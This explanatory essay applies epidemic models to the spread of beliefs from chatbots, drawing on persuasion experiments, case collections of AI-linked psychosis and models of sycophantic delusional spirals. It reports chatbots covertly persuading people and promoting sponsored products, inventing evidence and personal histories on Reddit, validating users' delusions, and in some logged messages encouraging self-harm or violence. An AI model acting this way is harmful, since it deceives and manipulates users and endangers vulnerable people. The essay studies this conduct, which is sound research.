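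Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The researchers estimated the equivalent shifts on a yes-or-no question about the policy at 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation was therefore about 11 times as effective by the first measure and 21 times by the second, and rounding explains only part of the difference. The percentages suit an epidemic model better, because a yes-or-no answer changes only when a person's attitude crosses a threshold.

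The 1-point change over eight weeks is the product of how often the policy came up and how often participants adopted the chatbot's view when it did. If covert argument works as well as open argument, with a 21% chance of adoption each time, the policy need only have come up in conversations with about one participant in twenty. If it came up once with every participant, the chance of adoption was only about 1%. A belief about something users ask about all the time could spread quickly in the first case, but any belief would spread slowly in the second. Counting the relevant conversations in the chat logs would distinguish the two cases.

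Adoption per conversation may have been lower too. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a few remarks in a conversation about something else will persuade less than 37 claims in a row. Openness itself is unlikely to have helped. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that people are harder to persuade when they know the chatbot intends to persuade them, and one form of disclosure reduced the shift on all 60 policy issues tested. The open conversation probably did better because it kept to the subject, although comparing whole conditions cannot confirm that.

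Covert influence can work well when the subject is certain to come up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were sponsored, which the participants did not know, and covert promotion by the chatbot nearly tripled the share who chose one of them. Every participant had come for a recommendation, so all were exposed, and presumably few had firm views about books they had never heard of. Choosing a free book is also a much smaller commitment than changing sides on economic policy.

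The router belief probably lies between the two. The woman who slept badly was looking for a cause and had no opinion about routers for the chatbot to overcome. But the router would also have been only one of several causes the chatbot suggested, perhaps alongside caffeine and late nights. The eight-week result makes rapid incidental spread unlikely for political opinions that users already hold, but it is much weaker evidence about answers to questions that users bring themselves.

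### From an average shift to an adoption rate

Suppose 1,000 people rate a claim 0 out of 100, and a conversation with a chatbot raises their average rating to 10. All of them may have moved to 10, or 100 of them may have moved to 100 while the rest stayed at 0. If a rating of at least 50 counts as adopting the belief, there are no adopters in the first case and 100 in the second.

People rarely all start at the same place, so a more realistic calculation needs a spread of initial ratings. Let these be roughly bell-shaped around 40 with a standard deviation of 20, which puts about two thirds of people between 20 and 60. If everybody rises by the same amount d, the new adopters are those who started within d points below the threshold T. Writing F(x) for the share of people who start below x, the chance that a person who has not yet adopted the belief will do so is

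p = [F(T) − F(T − d)] / F(T)

For a rise of 10 points and a threshold of 50, this is (0.69 − 0.50)/0.69, or about 28%. A threshold of 75 gives (0.96 − 0.89)/0.96, or about 7%, because far fewer people start just below it.

Now suppose the conversation convinces some people completely and leaves the rest unchanged. The average person starts 60 points short of 100, so one person in six has to rise to 100 to produce an average rise of 10. The chance of adoption is then about 17% at either threshold.

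| How the average rises by 10 points | Adoption, threshold 50 | Adoption, threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rises by 10 | 28% | 7% |
| One person in six jumps to 100 | 17% | 17% |

The same average shift can therefore come from adoption rates that differ by a factor of four. In the SIR example with the router, a fourfold error in β could turn an R0 of 3 into 0.75, which is too low for an outbreak.

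In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, arguments for a conspiracy theory shifted belief slightly more on average than arguments against it, by 13.6 points compared with 12.1. But only 7% of the people who heard arguments for the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 16% of those who heard arguments against it. If adoption required a change that large, the ranking would reverse. Some of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. A few people do move nearly all the way to certainty. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence.

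Hackenburg and colleagues also counted people who changed sides. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after a conversation with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after one with a human persuader. With an average shift of 13.9 points, this many could have changed sides only if a lot of the opponents started near the middle of the scale or moved further than average. Some would have crossed the middle without any persuasion, since people seldom give exactly the same rating twice. The 48% is therefore too high to use as an adoption rate without first subtracting the share of opponents in the control group who changed sides.

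*When AI Persuades* reports that in the election experiments, about one American in 25 and about one Canadian or Pole in ten would change their vote after a conversation. The average shift in points is not a reliable guide to the percentage of people converted. The two happen to match here, at four and ten, but the British figures were 13.9 points and 48%. Researchers could make their results useful in an epidemic model by publishing the share of participants who cross a stated threshold, minus the control group's share.

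### How many people have the conversation

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center survey figures in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. So about a fifth of American adults search for information with chatbots. But someone who only looks up recipes isn't exposed to a chatbot's claims about routers or tax policy. Estimating exposure to a particular claim requires the share of users who raise the subject in a given month, how often they return to it, and how often the chatbot's answer contains the claim.

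Few people accept when someone else invites them to talk with a chatbot about politics. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. In the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns used AI agents to text voters. Such an agent can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, but Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. That would be 170 out of 10,000 voters. If a fifth of those 170 changed their minds, roughly the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment, the campaign would gain about 35 people. If all 10,000 had to converse, as participants in an experiment do, the same rate would give about 2,000.

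The cost of getting people's attention also limits how much cheaper AI persuasion can be. Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments and a real-world simulation exercise. Simon reports that they estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This is a modest saving of between a quarter and a half, even though the AI conversation itself costs almost nothing.

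Differences in exposure can easily outweigh differences in persuasiveness. In the British experiments, the AI systems were three times as persuasive as ordinary people, whereas going from 1.7% of people replying to everyone taking part increases exposure nearly 60-fold. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about digital content in general, where the number of people who see something varies far more than its effect on each of them. Exposure to a belief through a chatbot depends largely on what users choose to ask, and no campaign has to pay for their attention.

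Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion hardly exists outside experiments. Republican groups accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion, since polls can be wrong for many reasons. It also has little bearing on chatbots that people choose to consult, because an advertisement is more like the single written message that persuaded people less than conversations did.

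### Paid participants

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure", a term used in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, let them leave only after two exchanges, and excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. These rules are sensible for measuring the effect of a conversation, but they fix exposure at 100%. Multiplying the result by a country's population would therefore assume that everyone there has the conversation.

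Experiments probably overestimate the chance of adoption as well. People who sign up to discuss politics with a stranger for 15 minutes are willing to read long replies, and Tadepalli suspects that they hold their views less firmly than people who would refuse. Costello and colleagues chose participants who were unsure about their conspiracy theory, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Researchers also told the chatbots to persuade, often with a strategy that earlier research had found most effective, whereas a developer's standing instructions usually don't ask for persuasion. The errors in exposure and adoption multiply, so an experiment that exaggerates exposure tenfold and adoption twofold produces a rate 20 times too high.

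Participants might also report a change of mind out of politeness, or because they guessed what the researchers hope to find. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the effect, since a small part of it remained months later.

Experiments could also underestimate adoption in some cases. Researchers usually assign the issue, so many participants spend 14 minutes on a policy they have never cared about. A user who asks a chatbot why she cannot sleep cares about the answer, expects the chatbot to know it, and can return the next night. Repeated conversations might change beliefs more than a single one does. The eight-week experiment found little sign of this for covert political argument, but its participants had not asked the chatbot to examine their views on economic policy.

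*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a case in which an AI seems to have been more persuasive outside the laboratory than in it. When contractors for OpenAI rated arguments like those on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers from Zurich then had the same model post on the forum without telling anyone, and it reached about the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on raters' opinions and the second on users' own reports of changing their minds. On the forum, the model also invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim. And people post on ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their views, so they had agreed to be persuaded, much as the paid participants had.

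## Which users are susceptible

The adoption rates so far are averages, which can hide large differences between users. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users have a 20% chance of adopting some belief in a given month, and the other 99% have a 0.1% chance. Among a million users, the small group produces 2,000 adoptions and the large group 990. So 1% of users account for about two thirds of the adoptions, although the average chance is 0.3%.

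If those chances stay the same and nobody drops the belief, 93% of the small group will have adopted it after a year, and monthly adoptions will have fallen from 2,990 to about 1,100. Adoptions fall because most of the likeliest adopters already hold the belief, even though no user has become less susceptible and the chatbot still gives the same answers. A developer that had updated its model during the year could easily credit the update wrongly with the fall.

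### Unequal susceptibility in an epidemic model

The same depletion happens when a belief passes from person to person. Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026), in *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations*, give each person a fixed susceptibility, Λ. If the average is set to 1, a person with Λ = 2 adopts at twice the average rate under the same exposure. When an outbreak begins with very few cases, their final-size equation becomes

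1 − z = average of e^(−R0 Λ z)

where the average runs over the whole population. If everybody has Λ = 1, this is the ordinary SIR formula. R0 depends only on the average susceptibility, because the first believer meets people of every kind.

In the example above, the small group is 200 times as susceptible as the rest, so Λ is about 67 for the 1% and 0.33 for everyone else. With an R0 of 3, the final size is 14%, compared with 94% if everyone were equally susceptible. Nearly all of the small group adopt the belief, as do 13% of the others. At first each believer convinces an average of three people, two of them from the 1%. Once few of that group are left to convince, the average falls to slightly below one, which is too low to keep the outbreak growing.

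Izyumtseva and colleagues prove that, for a given average susceptibility, the outbreak is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. They also show that the average susceptibility of people who have not yet adopted the belief falls as exposure accumulates, because the most susceptible tend to adopt first. The rate of this fall equals the variance of susceptibility among the people who remain, so the average falls faster when they differ more.

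Contacts work differently, because a person who talks to more people is more likely both to catch a belief and to pass it on. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, give the formula for this case:

R0 = (1 + ν²) β/γ

Here ν is the standard deviation of the number of contacts divided by its average. If a tenth of people have 5.5 times the average number of conversations and everyone else has half the average, ν is 1.5 and R0 is 3.25 times β/γ. A belief with a β/γ of 0.5 would die out if everyone had the same number of conversations, but in this population its R0 is about 1.6, so it can spread.

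For a given R0, though, both kinds of variation bring an outbreak under control sooner. With an R0 of 3 and no variation, new outbreaks become impossible once 67% of people have had the belief. Montalbán and colleagues derive thresholds for traits that follow a gamma distribution, in which most people are below average and a few are far above it. With the same R0 and a ν of 1, the threshold falls to 42% if people differ in susceptibility and 31% if they differ in contacts.

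Heavy chatbot use is more like high susceptibility than a high number of contacts. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day has more chances to adopt a belief from it, but does not expose anyone else by doing so. But if the heaviest users are also the most eager to recruit others, as may be the case with Spiral Personas, susceptibility and transmission rise together, which raises R0 as unequal contacts do. Izyumtseva and colleagues do not include this combination in their model.

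### Political opinions

Experiments on political persuasion have mostly found modest differences between groups in how much people are persuaded. The political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed a large number of survey experiments for his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*. He concluded that people who receive the same information tend to change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts, whatever their party, age or education. Supporters and opponents of a policy stay about as far apart, but both move slightly towards the side that the information favours.

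Two large studies of AI persuasion have similar findings, though neither is conclusive. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, giving 49 groups. The AI systems were clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them, by between 3.3 and 9.0 points. But this measures the AI's lead over humans, not its total effect. If the AI moved one group by 20 points and another by 8, while people moved them by 14 and 2, the lead would be 6 points in both groups even though the first was far more persuadable.

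The lead was 8.7 points among participants who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable. Some of this gap probably arises because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

The other evidence is indirect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that tailoring arguments to the user added only 0.43 points to their effect. The gain should have been larger if different people needed very different arguments. A small gain is consistent with some people being easier to persuade with any argument.

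Groups with similar averages can still contain unusually persuadable people, such as the 7% who moved 40 points or more towards a conspiracy theory. Comparing groups will reveal these people only if they share a trait that the researchers recorded. A very small minority could go unnoticed, because if 1% of participants moved 60 points further than the rest, the average would rise by only 0.6 points.

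### Who reports delusions

Collections of harmful cases suggest that some beliefs spread by chatbots are much more concentrated among certain users. The cases mostly involve delusions, which psychiatrists define as fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not change, and psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez names three strong predictors of a Spiral Persona: use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis; a history of mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury; and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. Lopez was surprised that sexual or romantic roleplay with a chatbot did not seem to matter. Lopez drew these conclusions from reading the accounts of affected users, without a comparison group of similar users who never acquired a persona. People who discuss their awakened chatbot under a pseudonym may also be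 unusually willing to discuss their drug use. An interest in mysticism that shows up on an account after the persona appears could be an effect of the persona.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Affected users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Clinicians found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Among the users who reported their own case, 55% had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The figure for all reports, about a third, is misleading because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses.

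Whether 55% is high depends on how common such diagnoses are among comparable chatbot users. If a quarter of those users have a diagnosis, the reports imply that people with a diagnosis are about 3.6 times as likely to be harmed as people without one. If half of them do, the figure is only 1.2 times. Both estimates assume that the two groups are equally likely to contact a support group, but people used to describing their mental health may be more willing to fill in the form.

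The collections are also not independent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on 19 users, some of whom the researchers also found through the Human Line Project, and others through social media, journalists and word of mouth. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, which makes sense for studying how delusional conversations unfold but means the sample cannot show who is at risk.

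### How common such cases are

Three sources provide a denominator for estimating prevalence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users whose messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts into a number of people. The other two sources are medical records. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of the notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words such as "ChatGPT", and Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports how many patients the centre had treated. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* describes a similar search in the Central Denmark Region. PsyPost gives the Danish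 study's detailed counts, and Fortune (2026) gives the number of patients whose records the researchers screened.

| Source | What counts as a case | Cases | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a user's messages | 0.07%, or about 560,000 people | 800 million users in one week |
| Psychiatric News, on Vanderbilt | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 (0.013%) | 215,712 mental health patients, December 2022 to April 2026 |
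| PsyPost, on Denmark | Delusions that worsened with chatbot use | 11 (0.02%) | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients |

OpenAI's weekly figure is about five times the share that Vanderbilt found over more than three years, even though Vanderbilt's patients were all receiving mental health care. The main reason is probably that OpenAI's figure also includes users who have psychosis for reasons unrelated to chatbots. OpenAI also warns that catching rare cases means accepting some false alarms. If the true share were 0.02% and the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, the measured share would be 0.07%, and most of the people flagged would be false alarms.

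The hospital figures have the opposite weakness, because they include only patients who sought treatment and whose clinicians learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. They are better read as minimum counts of recognised cases. The Danish search found 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, and the researchers judged that 38 of them had potentially been harmed, including the 11 with worsened delusions. The totals of 126 and 38 could have been much higher if clinicians had routinely asked about chatbots.

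Clinicians' impressions differ too. The Vanderbilt team began its search after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of such patients at his Boston hospital but did not see one. At the rate Vanderbilt found, a clinic would record, on average, one case for every 8,000 or so mental health patients, so many psychiatrists could go years without seeing one.

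The best available comparison between affected and unaffected patients also comes from Vanderbilt's records. The search found 73 people with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Of these, 28 had psychosis linked to using a chatbot, 17 had used a chatbot without apparent effect, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it. In the first group, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in either of the other groups. The 17 unaffected users are the more useful comparison because younger patients are more likely both to use chatbots and to be having a first episode, so age could explain part of the difference from patients with no recorded use. The groups are small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

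### Small shifts and rare beliefs

The political experiments suggest that people are about equally persuadable, whereas the case collections suggest that susceptibility varies. Both can be right, because the same amount of persuasion can have different results if some people start out much closer to adopting the belief.

A small vulnerable group can supply most new cases of delusion even if a conversation shifts everyone equally. In a hypothetical population, readiness to adopt a belief follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 for most users and 2 standard deviations higher for a vulnerable 1%. A conversation moves everyone up by 0.36 standard deviations, the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in the eight-week experiment. If a delusion begins at 4 standard deviations, the conversation pushes about one in 10,000 ordinary users past that point, compared with nearly 3% of the vulnerable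 group. The vulnerable 1% therefore supply almost three quarters of the new cases.

For an ordinary opinion with a threshold of 0.5, the same conversation would convert about 14% of ordinary users, and the vulnerable group would account for less than 1% of adoptions. Susceptibility can therefore be nearly uniform across a population for views on tax policy but extremely unequal for delusions. An SIR model with a single β might work reasonably well for the tax opinion if it spread from person to person, but it would greatly overestimate how far the delusion could spread.

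This explanation assumes that delusions lie at the far end of the same scale as ordinary beliefs, which is uncertain. The Vanderbilt cases fit the explanation fairly well. In 64% of them, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely set off new ones. The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed fit less well, because 45% described what seemed to be a new mental illness. But the raters often disagreed about that item, and a person can be close to a first episode before anyone notices.

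Persuasion experiments are unlikely to show which users are susceptible. At Vanderbilt's rate, Hackenburg and colleagues' 6,923 participants would include about one person who might develop psychosis linked to a chatbot. The participants' conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas the median user in the Human Line reports that gave a figure had been talking to a chatbot for a year. Some apparent differences in susceptibility may therefore be due to differences in exposure. Trying to induce delusions in vulnerable people would be unethical, so better evidence will probably have to come from following large numbers of ordinary users over time.

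### Are users gullible?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to influence than comparisons with disease imply. They check a claim against what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and honest, and want reasons before they change their minds. Mercier points out that Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism mainly where it was already common, and that most people who accepted Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria, did nothing about it. On this view, a belief spreads among people who have some use for it.

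Even the clinical cases give this view some support. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis turn to chatbots to explain experiences that confuse them. They are actively looking for answers, like the woman who wants to know why she cannot sleep. The Pizzagate argument applies less well. Of the reports to the Human Line Project, 33% mentioned a relationship breaking down and 17% mentioned losing a job, so at least some users did much more than entertain an odd idea, although people with milder experiences had less reason to write in.

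Hackenburg and colleagues tested vigilance more directly, by checking the claims that persuaders made. When more of a partner's claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. These results suggest that people do not reliably filter out falsehoods. They do not show that people will believe anything, since a wrong figure about hospital waiting times can be plausible and participants could not have looked up 37 claims in 14 minutes. Prior knowledge may have offered some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones.

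A modeller can accept most of Mercier's account and still use "susceptibility" as shorthand for what a person already believes, whom they trust and what they hope to find. The final-size equation works the same whether Λ differs because of antibodies or motives. But it requires Λ to stay fixed until a person adopts the belief, and trust can change before then. For example, a user who catches the chatbot in an obvious mistake becomes less susceptible to its next claim without having adopted the belief.

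Calling people susceptible because they adopted a belief doesn't explain why they adopted it. To be useful, the term has to predict adoption among people who have not yet discussed the belief with a chatbot. Researchers could measure prior belief, trust and motive in one group of users, estimate how strongly each is related to adoption, and test whether a score based on those estimates predicts adoption in a second group. If prior belief alone predicted adoption just as well, they could drop the score and ask people only what they already believe.

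Researchers could also test whether susceptibility is a general trait by measuring how many users adopt two unrelated beliefs. Suppose 10% of users adopt a belief about routers and 10% adopt one about diet. If the two are independent, 1% of users will adopt both. If all the adopters come from a susceptible fifth of the population, whose members have a separate 50% chance of adopting each belief, 5% will adopt both. A modeller would need a new estimate of who is susceptible for every belief if the overlap were 1%, but one estimate could serve for many if it were 5%.

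Susceptibility may also depend on the model. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 patients came to clinicians' attention after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which was known for agreeing with its users. The release cannot explain all 24 cases, because the search covered slightly more time after it than before, and chatbot use was growing throughout. But if a less agreeable chatbot would not have harmed some of those patients, researchers would have to estimate Λ for each combination of user and model.

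## How beliefs build and fade during and after conversations

In the SIR model, a person adopts a belief instantly and holds it at full strength until she drops it. Her daily chance of dropping it doesn't depend on how long she has held it. With the recovery rate of 0.1 per day from the router example, 37% of believers still hold the belief after ten days, 14% after twenty and 5% after thirty. Epidemiologists who need more detail build a separate model of how a pathogen multiplies inside the host and how the immune system clears it. Beliefs from chatbots need a similar model because they can grow over hours of conversation and fade over months.

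### The feedback account

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his case as an example of what a feedback loop might do.

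Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues proposed a feedback loop between user and chatbot, and compared it to folie à deux, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people in close contact come to share. In their account, as summarised in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), the user brings up a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user grows more convinced and sends a bolder message, which the chatbot also validates.

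Other researchers suspect that the delusion would have run much the same course without the chatbot's replies. Radio and television have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Transcripts full of agreement are to be expected under both accounts, so agreement alone isn't enough to tell which is right. The accounts differ over what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently. In an epidemic model, a chatbot in a feedback loop makes adoption more likely and recovery slower, while under the other account it has little effect on either.

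### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

To test whether the loop needs a careless or vulnerable user, Chandra and colleagues modeled a user who is neither. She wants to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether her router disturbs her sleep, and the true answer is no. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence and reports one. She then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

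Each piece of evidence is weak, pointing to the router with probability 3/5 if the router is to blame and 2/5 if it is not. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The parameter π is the share of sycophantic replies, which one group of researchers measured at 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025. At first, the user assumes every reply is impartial.

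Suppose she starts undecided, voices her suspicion and gets a reply that supports it. Such a reply is 1.5 times as likely if the router is to blame, so her odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and her belief from 50% to 60%. A second supporting reply brings her to 69%, a third to 77% and a fifth to 88%. Once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by twelve, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130, and she is more than 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if she gets there within 100 rounds.

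With an impartial chatbot, only 40% of replies point to the router, and the chance that they ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Sycophancy makes the replies depend on her belief. If she believes the falsehood with probability b, the next reply supports it with probability

πb + 0.4(1 − π)

This is more than one half when b is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. When π is 0.5, the tipping point is 60%, and a single misleading reply brings an undecided user to it. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, the tipping point is 50%, and half of all users end up convinced of the falsehood.

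The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user believed. It led some users to false beliefs too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π, so agreeing with users does harm beyond that of inventing evidence.

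One possible remedy is to restrict the chatbot to true statements, so that it can flatter the user only by choosing which true item to mention. When the user voices her suspicion, at least one of the two items supports it 64% of the time, and an always sycophantic chatbot will choose that one. The tipping point rises from 50% to about 71%, so spirals become rarer but do not disappear. The benefit depends on having only two items, a number the researchers chose for convenience. Most subjects that people discuss with chatbots involve far more than ten facts, and even with ten, the chatbot could find a true item in her favour more than 99% of the time, and the tipping point would fall back almost to 50%.

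The other remedy is to warn the user. An informed user starts with no idea how sycophantic the chatbot is, and infers both that and the answer to her question from its replies. She spiraled much less often than the naive user, and very sycophantic chatbots were less dangerous to her than moderately sycophantic ones because their sycophancy was easier to detect. With both remedies together, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot once π reached 0.2. An informed user was worse off with the truthful sycophant than with the inventive one, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

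However, if the informed user understands how the chatbot works, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the values of π she considered possible. This is because evidence that favours a false answer by 99 to 1 can't turn up more often than that. The rates of up to 50% apply to the naive user, who does the arithmetic correctly but is wrong about how the chatbot picks its evidence. Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling, which suggests that real users do not discount flattery as thoroughly as the informed user does.

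In the model, users never forget anything, hear evidence only from the chatbot, and give its tenth reply as much weight as its first. Short experiments cast doubt on this equal weighting. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message against a conspiracy theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, so the later replies added little. But the chatbots in these experiments argued for one side throughout, while the model's loop requires a chatbot that follows the user's views.

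### Inside the chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* defined 28 features of messages, such as claims of sentience or expressions of romantic interest, and used a language model to look for them in 391,562 messages from 19 users. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by telling someone that an insight was worth billions.

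The median conversation had only 14 messages, about seven of them replies. Seven supporting replies in a row would take Chandra and colleagues' naive user to about 94%, short of their threshold, so a spiral would usually need a longer conversation or a belief that carries over to the next one. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who already intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to prompt them.

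Chatbots did not reliably challenge users, even in a crisis. The researchers checked by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. The researchers also checked 82 messages in which users expressed thoughts of violence against others, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only about 17%. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, and other models may respond differently.

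### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same logs, 390,447 messages from 19 people, to estimate who influences whom. A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if its writer apparently believed something impossible or highly implausible. Fiction, jokes and figures of speech did not count. The model gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages.

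The researchers then modelled four paths: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to her later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. On each path, a delusional message adds one unit to a running total, z, which shrinks by a fixed proportion every time the person or chatbot at the receiving end takes a turn:

z(t) = e^(−λ) [z(t − 1) + u(t)]

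Here u(t) is the number of new delusional messages on that path and λ is the rate of decay. The model multiplies the total by a strength β and adds the result to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the next message endorses a delusion. A half-life is the number of turns a message takes to lose half its influence.

The strengths overstate a message's first effect, because its influence decays once before it acts. The user's influence on the chatbot has a strength of 5.68, but only 22% of that, or about 1.26, remains by the next reply. The last two columns of the table show what the estimates imply for the odds of a delusional message after one earlier delusional message and after an unbroken run of them.

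| Path | Strength | Half-life in turns | Odds after one | Odds after a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 5 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 2.5 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 20 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 50 |

The last column differs so much from the one before it because influences that fade slowly add up. If a fraction r of the total survives each turn and a new delusional message arrives every turn, the total settles at 1/(1 − r) times the effect of one message. With a half-life of 2.52 turns, r is 0.76, so a long run of messages has 4.2 times the influence of one. With a half-life of 0.46 turns, r is 0.22 and the factor is only 1.3. These factors apply to the log-odds, so the odds themselves rise steeply.

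For a typical participant, the chatbot has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion when nothing delusional has come before. One delusional message from the user raises this to 21%. If the chatbot has been endorsing delusions at every turn, its own earlier messages keep the chance near 80%, even if the user has stopped expressing them. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps spinning after the user sets it in motion. This persistence is plausible because the prompt includes the chatbot's earlier replies. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't remember its own replies, so the model may understate how long a spiral lasts.

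The chatbot's direct effect on the user is weaker. One delusional reply raises the chance that her next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%, and an unbroken run of them raises it to 11%. A run of her own delusional messages raises it far more. Over the logs as a whole, though, the chatbots' messages and the users' own earlier messages influenced users about equally, because the chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users did. The strength of the chatbot's effect also varied across participants, with a standard deviation half the average, but this figure is rough because there were only 19 people.

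### Prediction and cause

To test the feedback account, Mehta and colleagues compared the full model with a one-way version in which users influence chatbots but chatbots have no effect on users. The full model fitted significantly better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters, where anything above about 8 would count as significant. But users wrote roughly 181,000 messages, and with that many, even a small improvement is highly significant. On average, the full model gave what each user did next a probability about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model did, so the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but only slightly.

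Prediction over time also doesn't prove causation, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a user spends an evening working on a theory of faster-than-light travel. She and the chatbot will both produce delusional messages until she goes to bed, so the chatbot's messages will help predict hers even if she would have written the same things in a notebook. An experiment could test whether the chatbot's messages cause the user's, but it would have to prolong people's delusions.

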